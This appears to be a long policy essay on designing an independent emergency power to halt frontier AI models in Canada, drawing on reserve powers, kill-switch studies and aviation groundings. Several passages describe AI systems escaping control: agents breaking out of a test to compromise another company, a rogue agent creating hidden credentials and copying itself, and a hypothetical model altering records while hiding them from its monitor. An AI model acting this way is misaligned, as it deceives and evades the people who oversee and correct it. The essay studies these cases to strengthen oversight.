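In 1926, Byng blocked the election King wanted by refusing to sign an order. Nobody else had to do anything, and King could not get the election from anyone else. A stop order needs much more cooperation because, after the holder signs it, engineers have to carry out the shutdown on machines that may belong to another company or be in another country.

Howard Lutnick's order of June 2026 was easy to carry out because one American company controlled access to both models. The company cut users off within about five hours. The next model that someone needs to stop might be running on hardware its developer does not control, or the developer might refuse to comply.

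### From user accounts to the power supply

AI has no red button because powerful systems run across many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but people can interrupt them at several points. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes options ranging from disconnecting chips to blocking the software and networks through which a model acts. At each level, somebody has the technical control to carry out an order, though not necessarily the developer.

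| Where the halt happens | Who carries it out | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer or a company reselling the model | Chosen accounts, addresses or countries | People who open new accounts or hide their location |
| Model service | The developer | All answers from servers the developer controls | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Cloud | The cloud provider | The rented computers a system runs on | Copies with another provider; accounts nobody knows about |
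| Data centre | The building's operator | Everything running in the building, including unrelated services | Copies in other buildings |
| Power | The electricity company or grid operator | The building's outside supply | Machines running on backup power |

Most of these levels allow both narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, closing accounts may be enough. But if an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) escapes without its operator noticing, stopping it could take several broad measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want whoever issues an order to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive remedy, who controls that remedy, and how to check that it worked.

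Finding the source of an attack can take days. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, an override holder with full legal authority would not have known which company to send a stop order to.

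A company that decides to stop a model it runs may be able to do so very quickly. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure covers only jobs on OpenAI's own systems, not copies of a model on someone else's servers. It also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

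### Cutting the electricity

The last resort against a rogue AI is to pull the plug. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. They put it last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

They consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify, and set aside a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer cannot shut it down, because the licence gave the developer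 no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Cancelling the agent's passwords doesn't work either, because it has created others that nobody has listed.

If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the government's realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. Cutting the building's network connections would mean reaching many private companies, and a single missed connection could defeat the attempt. Cutting the grid supply might achieve nothing at first, because backup power is designed to take over. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running this way, and officials should expect the same to happen again. They would then need somebody to turn off the backup supply too, probably the same operator whose refusal had led them to try the grid.

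Officials may also struggle to find the building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it can be done at many more sites, including small and inconspicuous ones. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot move quickly, but if it can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it, cutting the power will probably not work.

A Canadian statute could remove much of the legal doubt and require data centres to be able to cut their backup power on command. But Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The same complaint applies to an override modelled on the reserve powers, because its designers could learn a lot from Canada's constitution about who should decide, but nothing about how to shut off a data centre's backup generators.

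### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Where the two classifications differed, Perez applied rules he had written in advance, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

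In 972 of those cases, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the developer or another private organisation most often stopped it (76 cases), followed by government officials (58), courts (41), platforms or cloud providers (34), and automatic cut-offs inside the system (32).

Perez also judged that in 632 cases where nothing stopped the system, a stop had been possible but nobody had set one up. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and the other 126 lacked the technology. This seems a strong argument for new legal powers in general, but less so for autonomous systems, which an override would often have to deal with. Of the 35 cases involving them, 30 lacked the technology, so a stop order would have been useless unless somebody had already built a way to obey it. Still, 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents,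 so they are very little evidence about frontier models.

The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often people can stop AI. The database collects reported failures, so it will seldom include a system that somebody quietly switched off in time. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. Most of the incidents involved problems such as deepfakes and misinformation, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

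The classification is uncertain too. In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed about what had stopped the system. They agreed about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and reclassified five. The large share of legal gaps also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. His finding that institutions do most of the stopping looks more reliable, because it doesn't depend on judging what could have happened.

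The law gives those institutions little help. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could restart.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off those copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that the spread of models could make controlling them impossible.

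They also assessed how ready the technical remedies were. Tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres faced no technological hurdles. The remedies that would have helped most with a published model were making models run only on particular hardware and preventing users from retraining them for dangerous purposes, but neither had even a working prototype.

A stop order could still make such a model harder to get or use. The holder of the override power could order websites to remove the file, order cloud companies not to run it, and forbid banks and hospitals to use it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2014, when it held that Google could be required to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the linked page was lawful and stayed online.

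This would do nothing about copies people already had, and the most dangerous users would be the least likely to delete theirs. Even a law-abiding company's deletion is hard to verify. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete models built from users' images, the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. An override over deployed models would mostly come too late for published weights. The important decision is whether to publish them, and a government that wants a say in it needs a power that applies before release.

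### When other services depend on the model

An order that everyone obeys can still do harm. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that the rules introduced afterwards concerned how to secure a train after it has stopped.

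A hospital that used a frontier model to manage drug orders would need similar rules. If the model went offline, nurses would have to know which orders it had completed and how to handle the rest. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that authorities who have not mapped such dependencies may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services unrelated to the incident.

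The holder could exempt hospitals for a few days while they switched to something else. Whether this is sensible depends on the danger. If criminals have found a way round a model's safeguards, letting known hospitals keep using it adds little risk, and Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations on roughly that basis. But if the model has begun to deceive its operators, a hospital is one of the worst places to leave it running. The holder therefore needs to know what kind of failure has occurred before granting an exemption, and may not know that on the first night.

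### Britain's objection and Canada's position

The British government gave a broader reason for rejecting a shutdown power in September 2026. In *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, Lloyd (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British block would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

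Lord Clement-Jones had already called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the clause with Alex Sobel. Miotti had argued that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut a system down when a threat arises on its own soil, TechRound reports.

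The two sides were mostly talking about different dangers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a power to shut down data centres in the UK. If a runaway agent is operating from a data centre near London, the British government is the one that can order the operator to act. The Cabinet Office is right that such an order would not stop a criminal in another country from using a model hosted in California, but the power can still be worth having if it works against other threats.

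The government does not seem to think that foreign developers are beyond its influence, either, since its October amendment would let it inspect them.

Canada could do much the same as Britain. A Canadian holder could halt a system in a Canadian data centre, forbid Canadian organisations to use a model, or tell a foreign developer to cut off its Canadian users. A developer with customers and staff in Canada would probably obey. In the *Equustek* case of 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain websites from its search results in every country. But a federal court in California then blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. American courts would probably also block a Canadian order to shut down an American model for users in the United States.

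To stop a model worldwide, Canada would therefore have to persuade the developer or the American government. An independent holder might be more persuasive than a minister, because foreigners would have less reason to suspect a trade dispute or a political grudge. Aviation offers some precedent. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. Foreign regulators did not have to wait for the American decision, though this does not prove that they forced it.

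Using such a power could lead developers to launch in Canada last, for fear of a stop order. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States, and she attributes the delays to regulation. The figures concern regulation in general rather than shutdown powers.

A middle power is also more likely to receive a stop order than to issue one that binds anyone abroad. America's allies found this in June, when no Canadian override could have kept Fable 5 running. ITPro quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, as saying that reliance on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Boost sells the domestic alternative, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the events of June showed that the danger is real.

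### What has to happen before a restart

Aviation law is a better model for ending a stop than the private talks that restored Fable 5. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established why two of the aircraft had crashed. The order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could finish their flights.

The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. As Perez recounts, investigators traced the problem to flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. Before airlines could fly the plane again, the FAA required software changes and new pilot training, and set out the repairs that every plane needed "before further flight". It made the aircraft's return depend on removing the danger, and did not set a date or wait for the accident investigations to finish.

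The FAA could not include those repairs in its first order because it did not yet know what was wrong. Issuing the order without them was workable because aviation had an established way to approve repairs. AI has no equivalent, so a company that receives a stop order without specified repairs has to negotiate with the official who issued it, as Anthropic did in June.

The holder of an override should therefore name the suspected danger on the first night. By the time the House of Commons votes on the order about a week later, the holder should also have said what the developer must fix, which tests would show that the problem is fixed, and who will run them. Members would then know what they were voting to continue. If the developer passed the tests, the order would end without anyone's permission, and the holder could not ask for unrelated favours.

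Specific conditions would also help an order survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The department then replaced the order with one that had much the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. The holder of an AI override should not be able to get around a court ruling this way, which is another reason to require new evidence before a second order.

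Some conditions will be much harder to write than others. Testers can retry a known jailbreak and count how often it works. But if a model has deceived its testers, passing another test proves much less, and the developer may have no fix to offer. The House should then set a date to vote again, so that the order does not continue indefinitely just because nobody knows how to satisfy it.

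## How an unused power stays usable

No Governor General has publicly refused a prime minister an election since 1926. Prime ministers may avoid improper requests because they know a Governor General might refuse. Their requests may have been reasonable anyway. Or Governors General may no longer dare to use the power. The public record would look the same in each case, so the number of years since a power's last use is poor evidence of whether it still works.

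An AI override would run into this problem early. After ten years without a stop order, supporters would say that developers had been careful because they feared one, and critics would say that the office was a waste of money. Neither side could prove its claim. If the holder's staff had forgotten how to act, people might not notice until an emergency.

### Disallowance and reservation

Canada's constitution still contains two powers over the provinces that Ottawa stopped using long ago. Disallowance lets the federal cabinet, acting through the Governor General, annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Baldwin explains in *B.C. resident starts petition to enact Federal Disallowance Power* that the law ends on the day the Lieutenant Governor informs the provincial legislature of the decision. Reservation lets a Lieutenant Governor hold a bill that the legislature has passed for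 the federal cabinet to decide, instead of approving or rejecting it.

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* counts 112 disallowed provincial laws. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act* (2019) gives 121, most of them under the first prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald. That total looks like 112 with two digits swapped. *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) also gives 121, but its figures for separate periods (65, 31 and 16) add up to 112. Lieutenant Governors have reserved about 70 bills.

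Early governments used disallowance freely, on grounds as broad as a law being "contrary to reason, justice and natural equity". They used it especially against Manitoba and British Columbia, which caused lasting resentment in the west, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019). Later prime ministers increasingly left disputes over provincial jurisdiction to the courts. Reservation became unnecessary as communications between Ottawa and the provincial capitals improved.

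Forsey recalls in *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent* that by the 1930s people widely assumed disallowance was becoming obsolete. Ottawa had not annulled a provincial law since 1924, and in March 1937 the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, told the House that the government had not used the power for many years. Five months later, Mackenzie King's cabinet disallowed three Alberta laws, two of which were part of the Social Credit government's attempt to control the banks. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that the powers of disallowance and reservation were still valid.

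The revival was brief. Ottawa last disallowed a law in 1943, when it annulled an Alberta ban on selling land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a pacifist religious group that farms communally.

Reservation ended more awkwardly. It was last used in 1961, when Frank Bastedo, the Lieutenant Governor of Saskatchewan, reserved a bill about mineral contracts without consulting Ottawa. John Diefenbaker's cabinet had not expected this and soon approved the bill. Bastedo had the legal power, but it had gone unused for so long that he had no recent practice to follow and no support from the federal government, which the power was meant to serve.

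### Dormant or dead

Desuetude is the loss of a power through long disuse, even though the text granting it has not been repealed. Under the definition that the constitutional scholar Richard Albert gives in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, a written constitutional rule stops binding politicians only when they have knowingly left it unused for a long period and publicly repudiated it.

That second condition helps explain what happened in 1990, when Prime Minister Brian Mulroney was afraid the Senate would block his new sales tax. Section 26 of the 1867 Act allowed the appointment of extra senators, but nobody had ever used it, and some scholars thought it was no longer valid. Mulroney used it to add eight senators. The Blog of the APA's *Combating Canada's Notwithstanding Clause* (2025) uses this case to argue that disallowance is still valid too. But section 26 had merely gone unused,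 whereas several generations of federal politicians have deliberately declined to disallow provincial laws. The comparison shows that disuse alone does not end a power, which Albert would accept.

The notwithstanding clause, section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, is a better warning against declaring a power dead. It lets a legislature pass a law that operates despite some of the rights in the Charter. From 2005 to 2018 no province introduced a bill that used it. Albert's chapter *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* was published in October 2018. The clause's revival began that year, and provinces invoked it thirteen times between then and December 2025. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* that Quebec had validly used the clause in Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing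 religious symbols at work.

| Power | Record of use | Longest or current gap | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding senators (section 26) | Once, in 1990 | 123 years before its first use | Usable |
| Notwithstanding clause | 16 provincial laws in force before 2018; 13 invocations since, by December 2025 | 2005 to 2018 | In regular use |
| Disallowance | 112 provincial laws | Since 1943 | Legally intact; the government has renounced it |
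| Reservation | About 70 provincial bills | Since 1961 | Legally intact; no sign of revival |
| Refusing a federal dissolution | Once, in 1926 | Since 1926 | Most scholars think it usable |

Provinces' renewed use of the notwithstanding clause has led to calls to revive disallowance, the federal power to annul provincial laws. Ottawa had stopped using the power partly because the courts could deal with bad laws, but a province that invokes the clause can keep a law in force even if it violates Charter rights. In 2025 Alberta did this with a law that, among other things, requires parental consent before teachers use a child's preferred pronouns. In *Letter to PM Carney*, McPherson (2025), a New Democratic MP, asked the prime minister to consider disallowing the law and wrote that the power "remains fully in force". A petition for disallowance opened four days later and had nearly 23,000 signatures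 by the end of the month.

On 26 March 2026 the minister Joël Lightbound told the House that Ottawa had not used disallowance since 1943 "and it will not be used by this government", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #100 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*. Two weeks later, Liberal delegates considered a resolution to use the power on provincial laws that invoke the notwithstanding clause proactively, which CPAC's *2026 Liberal Convention* (2026) lists among the motions for debate. They voted it down after Lightbound spoke against it, CKPG Today's *Liberals adopt policy to restrict kids from social media* (2026) reports. The one-year limit for annulling Alberta's law expires around the end of 2026.

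Politicians have passed up chances to delete disallowance, but this is weak evidence that the power is still usable, because amending Canada's constitution is so difficult that a useless clause can survive for generations. A 1971 constitutional plan would have abolished both powers, but the 1982 changes left them in place. The text of another proposal to remove them, from 2005, is on openparliament.ca.

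Disallowance is probably still lawful, so a court would be unlikely to save Alberta's law if the cabinet annulled it. Politically, though, the power is close to being the "historic relic" that the Centre for Constitutional Studies calls it. Lightbound's statement is the sort of public repudiation that Albert's definition requires, and it is stronger than Lapointe's of 1937 because Lightbound made a promise about the future. But he spoke only for "this government", and the example of 1937 is a good reason not to be certain.

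### Why refusing an election is different

Ottawa disallowed more than a hundred laws, while a governor general has refused a federal dissolution only once, when Byng did so in 1926. Yet most constitutional writers treat the power to refuse a dissolution as still usable and disallowance as defunct or nearly so.

The power to refuse a prime minister's request for an election has stayed usable partly because only the Governor General can exercise it, whereas the courts took over most of the work of disallowance. Another reason is that a prime minister asks for a dissolution every few years, and the Governor General has to grant or refuse it. Even when the answer is obvious, the office still receives the request, takes advice on it and signs the papers.

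Judith Guichon's refusal of an election in British Columbia in 2017 also helped keep the power usable by giving Canadians a recent and successful example, which disallowance lacks. And the federal government has never renounced the power to refuse an election. Even its 1968 manual allowed refusal in rare cases.

A Governor General can also keep a power alive while granting what the prime minister wants. In December 2008 Michaëlle Jean kept Stephen Harper at her residence for more than two hours before agreeing to prorogue Parliament. She later said she wanted people to understand that the decision warranted reflection. Signing at once would have been stronger evidence that a Governor General has no choice.

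The holder of an AI override would have no such routine. Nobody would need the holder's signature every few years, so the office might go a decade without making a decision. A statute could create a routine by requiring developers to notify the holder of each major release and giving the holder a week to object. But every release would then need the holder's tacit approval, which would turn a rarely used power into a licensing system in constant use.

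### How an override would decay

An unused override's definition of the models it covers would probably go out of date before its other provisions. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today, just enough to meet the American AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, would cost $12.5 million in three years, and a developer could build an equally dangerous model that the law wouldn't cover. A threshold based on computing operations would have the same problem, because better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

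A fixed threshold can also become too low. If ordinary companies start training models above it for ordinary purposes, the holder will be responsible for hundreds of systems and know few of them well.

People's skills fade too, and a small office can lose them when two or three people leave. When Canada's cabinet first used the Emergencies Act, 34 years after it became law, officials never supplied the promised threat assessment. Practice might have exposed that problem, though long disuse may not have caused it.

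Unused equipment can look ready for years without working. The United States has long had a system that lets the president address the public through every radio and television station in an emergency. No president had used it when the government first tested it nationwide in November 2011. Some stations received garbled sound, and others received nothing. Years of local tests had not shown whether the whole system worked. Congress later required a nationwide test at least every three years.

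All these weaknesses would appear at once, because the holder would probably first use the override in a hurry, on incomplete evidence, against a developer with good lawyers. The courts would have no earlier stop order to compare it with. Byng also had no federal precedent in 1926, but he only had to withhold a signature.

### Drills

The cheapest drill is a tabletop exercise. The holder of the power receives an invented report on a Friday evening and has to decide whom to call, what to order and what reasons to give. This would show whether the phone numbers were right and whether the lawyers could draft an order in an hour, but not whether the order would actually stop a model.

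To test the override, a developer has to switch something off. It could move a small share of users to an earlier model for an hour, after notifying hospitals and other sensitive customers. Every few years, it could shut down a whole service at a quiet time. The override holder's staff should watch and time each step, because a company grading its own test has an obvious reason to be generous.

Drills can go wrong. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had no ready procedure for cancelling a false alert. A drill for an AI override should therefore include restarting the systems as well as stopping them, and should use codes that cannot issue a real order.

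Frequent live drills might also make a real shutdown seem less serious. An official who has shut down a model every spring for six years may be less reluctant to do it outside a drill. This is a reason to hold live drills rarely, but not to abandon them, because an official whose switch has never been tested may be too frightened to use it.

### Updating and renewal

The definition of a frontier model should be revised at least once a year. Under the American bill, the Secretary could change it, but a minister with that power could quietly exclude a friendly company's model. It would be safer if the holder of the override proposed the change and the House could reject it. The holder could also publish a list of the models covered, so that developers and their customers knew whether the override applied to the models they built or used. If the holder missed a yearly revision, the old list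 should remain in force.

A list also has drawbacks. Developers would lobby to stay off it, and customers might wrongly take a listing to mean that a model was dangerous or that somebody had checked it. The law would also need to let the holder of the power act against an unlisted model in an emergency, since the most worrying system may be one that nobody knew about when the list came out.

Renewal by the legislature is harder to judge. If the power expires every few years unless members vote to keep it, they have to review it regularly, and a vote to renew gives an unelected holder some democratic support. But members can also cite the power's disuse as a reason to let it expire.

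After the attacks of September 2001, Canada's Parliament gave the police a power of preventive arrest and judges a power to compel testimony about terrorism, and set both to expire after about five years. By 2007, the police had never made a preventive arrest under the law, and nobody had completed a hearing to compel testimony. The government said the powers might still be needed, while opponents said the record showed they were unnecessary. The House of Commons voted 159 to 124 that year to let them lapse, and Parliament brought them back in 2013.

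The opponents may have been right about those powers, which seriously threatened civil liberties. But the vote shows how a legislature is likely to treat an override that has worked by deterrence, because a record of no use doesn't reveal whether the power was effective or irrelevant. Renewal can also become a formality. A use of the notwithstanding clause expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, and Quebec renewed its use for Bill 21 in 2024 without much difficulty.

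An expiry date would also give the cabinet an easy way to get rid of the override. A majority government could let it lapse by never scheduling the renewal vote, without having to repeal it openly. It would be better for the power to continue unless Parliament repealed it, with a compulsory review every five years that included a debate and a recorded vote. Members who wanted to abolish the office would then have to do so in public.

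### Reasons for not acting

If the holder examined a serious report and decided against a stop order, a short published explanation would show that the holder was paying attention. It would also help build a body of argument about when to use such a power, which AI lacks. After several such decisions, developers would better understand what the trigger meant, and a court reviewing the first real order would have something to compare it with. Over time, the published reasons could help keep the override usable, as Guichon's refusal and Jean's long meeting did for the reserve powers.

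The explanations would have to leave out dangerous details, and they should sometimes come months later. Naming a model too soon could frighten its users over a report that turned out to be wrong. A developer might study the explanations to learn how much it could do without being stopped. If the holder cleared a model that later caused great harm, critics would quote the explanation, and a holder who feared that might issue orders mainly for self-protection.

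Publishing reasons for every minor complaint would cause a different problem, gradually turning the holder into the industry's everyday regulator. The office would need more staff to write the reasons, and developers would start asking for favourable ones before a launch. The Blog of the APA describes a similar effect with the notwithstanding clause, in which each use makes the next seem less exceptional and provoke less public anger. Disallowance was once used heavily, and the resentment this left in the west still counts against reviving it.

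The holder should therefore publish reasons only after formally considering a stop order, and another body should handle routine inspections and complaints. That body could also run the drills, with the holder taking part. The holder would lose some daily contact with developers and know their models less well, so the inspectors' reports would have to make up for it.

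## A design worked through and tested on the 1926 sequence

The easiest way to find the weak points of an independent override is to draft one and test it against a crisis. The statute described here is an illustration that nobody has proposed, and its numbers are placeholders.

### An illustrative statute

| Part | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Five commissioners, each with a single ten-year term. Both Houses approve appointments, and both must ask for a removal, for a cause the statute defines | The reserve powers, for a non-partisan holder outside the cabinet; the terms of office come from neither |
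| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that a model risks severe harm, or a developer's failure to run a required test or admit inspectors. Continuing an order on the first ground beyond seven days takes substantial evidence that severe harm is present or imminent | The Emergencies Act, for "reasonable grounds"; the rest from neither |
| Orders | The least disruptive order that will contain the danger: block accounts, disable an ability, return to an earlier version, or withdraw the model in Canada | Neither |
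| First day | The commissioner on duty can act alone, but three of the five must confirm the order within 24 hours | Neither |
| Notice | The commission tells the developer, the prime minister and the Speaker what danger it suspects within one hour, and publishes a summary within 24 | Neither, though Byng gave King written reasons the next day |
| Ratification | The House of Commons votes within seven calendar days, after a committee sworn to secrecy has examined the evidence. Without a majority, the order ends | The Emergencies Act, with a stricter deadline; the reserve powers, for making elected politicians take responsibility |
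| Expiry | 30 days after ratification, unless the House renews the order | The Emergencies Act |
| Court review | The Federal Court can cancel an unlawful order and must hear an urgent challenge within three days | Practice under the Emergencies Act; the deadline comes from neither |
| Restart | Before the House votes, the commission states what the developer must repair, which tests would prove the repair and who will run them. If the developer passes, the order ends | Neither; aviation law is the nearest model |
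| Inquiry | An independent inquiry reports within 60 days of the order | The Emergencies Act, but much faster |

The commission would need inspectors, who would work for a separate body. The government has proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission to oversee privacy in the private sector and a new law on social media, and it could supply the inspectors if Parliament widened its mandate. *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the regulator could issue binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of a company's global revenue. It would be poorly suited to hold the override itself because it would be in constant dispute with technology companies over other matters.

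The developer's engineers may notice a danger before any inspector. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California made refineries authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one, as Perez recounts. The illustrative statute would similarly let any employee of a developer report a danger to the inspectors without going through a manager.

The design takes hardly any of its wording from the reserve powers, which are largely unwritten. They are the reason for putting the holder of the override outside the cabinet and for making elected politicians take responsibility afterwards. Parliament cannot ensure by law that the override is rarely used, because that would depend on how often the trigger occurred and how the commissioners responded.

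### A repeat of 1926

Suppose no party has a majority in the House, and the federal tax and pension departments depend on a fictional American frontier model called Tamarack. One Friday, inspectors find that Tamarack has altered some payment records and hidden the changes from the software that monitors it. The previous version has the same fault. At 6 p.m. the commissioner on duty orders the developer to withdraw Tamarack from Canada, and on Saturday four of the five commissioners confirm the order.

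The minister responsible for pensions objects that payments will be late, that unelected commissioners have overruled the government, and that they should have consulted American officials first, much as King wanted Byng to cable London. The statute gives her no veto, does not require the commission to consult anyone abroad, and keeps the order in force while she argues, but it can't make her want the shutdown to go well.

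On Monday her department switches to another company's model. An old security rule stops the new model from approving payments, so staff approve them by hand, and by Tuesday 200,000 pensioners are waiting for their money. An old rule unrelated to the original dispute also helped bring down Meighen's ministry. But Meighen wanted his government to succeed, whereas this minister runs the replacement for Tamarack and gains politically if the replacement fails.

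The statute could require departments to practise the switch every year and publish the results. The public would then know whether the replacement worked before anyone had a reason to let it fail. If it worked in March and failed in June, the minister would have to explain why, though nobody could easily prove that she had neglected it on purpose.

On Wednesday the government asks the House to declare the order invalid because one commissioner confirmed it by telephone. The statute would let the House vote only on whether the order should continue, and would leave defects of form to the Federal Court, to avoid a repeat of the 1926 vote on Meighen's acting ministers. The sworn committee votes seven to four to report that the evidence supports the order. On Thursday the House ratifies the order by 168 votes to 167. A mistaken vote could still decide a result that close, and some members will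 have voted because of the late pensions rather than the model.

The prime minister then asks for an election. The last one was two years ago and nobody else can form a government, so the Governor General agrees. Canadian election campaigns last at least 36 days, so the 30-day order would expire before election day unless a judge could extend it. The new House should also have to vote on the order within 30 days of the election. The House elected in October 1925 did not meet for ten weeks, so without that deadline an extension could run for months. If the prime minister had asked on Wednesday, as King did before the censure vote, a judge would have had to decide alone whether an order that no elected body had approved should last through the campaign.

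The prime minister campaigns against government by commission. The commissioners can publish their reasons but, like Byng, cannot campaign in reply. The government wins a majority, the new House rejects the order, and Tamarack returns the same day.

This election is no clearer a verdict on the commission than the 1926 election was on Byng, but it could do more damage to the commission than that election did to the Governor General's office. King's victory did not let him abolish the Governor General's powers, and today every province would have to agree to change the office. But the commission exists under an ordinary statute, which the new majority can repeal if the Senate agrees. Unless the statute is repealed, the commissioners keep their posts, because the House cannot have them removed without the Senate.

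Suppose the inquiry then finds that Tamarack was dangerous. The commission can issue a new order on the new evidence, but the majority can end it within a week. Against a determined majority, the statute therefore guarantees a halt of about a week, published reasons and a recorded vote. After that, the outcome depends on members and voters.

### An order that never comes

In the opposite case, inspectors report a method of bypassing another model's safeguards that gives criminals some help in attacking hospital computers. The hospitals also use the model, and testers disagree about how much the method helps. The commissioners vote three to two to wait for more tests. Nineteen days later, criminals use the method. Hospitals in two provinces lose their records for a week, and 30 patients die.

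Commissioners would probably make this mistake more often than they would stop a model needlessly. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, points out that a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations. He thinks these effects would discourage people from using even a switch that was trivial to build.

People hesitate even when the danger is in front of them. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez notes that the transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. This is slight evidence that reminders help. But training and a clear duty are not always enough. Pilots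 are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around again, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Presumably most continue because the landing usually turns out fine, and commissioners would likewise remember warnings that came to nothing.

The statute can at least make clear who knew what. It should require the commission to tell the sworn committee within a day whenever it considers an order, even if it decides against one. The inquiry would then have a record of the three-to-two vote and the reasons on each side.

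But no elected politician would be responsible for the decision to wait. A stop order lapses after a week unless the House adopts it, whereas a decision not to issue one could last until the commissioners chose to review it. A decision not to act should lapse too. If the commission had to decide again after 14 days, using whatever tests had finished, it would have reconsidered the hospital report five days before the attack.

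Members could also force a decision. Under the Emergencies Act, twenty members of the House can trigger a debate on ending an emergency. Under this design, the same number could require the commission to say within two days whether it will act. This would work only if they knew about the danger, and in the hospital case only the members sworn to secrecy did.

After 30 deaths, many people would want to dismiss the three commissioners who voted to wait. The statute should permit dismissal if they ignored the report, but not if they studied it and misjudged it. Otherwise commissioners would learn to vote for a stop order whenever they were in doubt, and stop orders would become common.

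### How many false alarms to accept

How often the commission ought to act depends on the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of a stop, L the loss from an emergency that nobody stops, and p the probability that the danger is real. If a stop always works, acting costs C and waiting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

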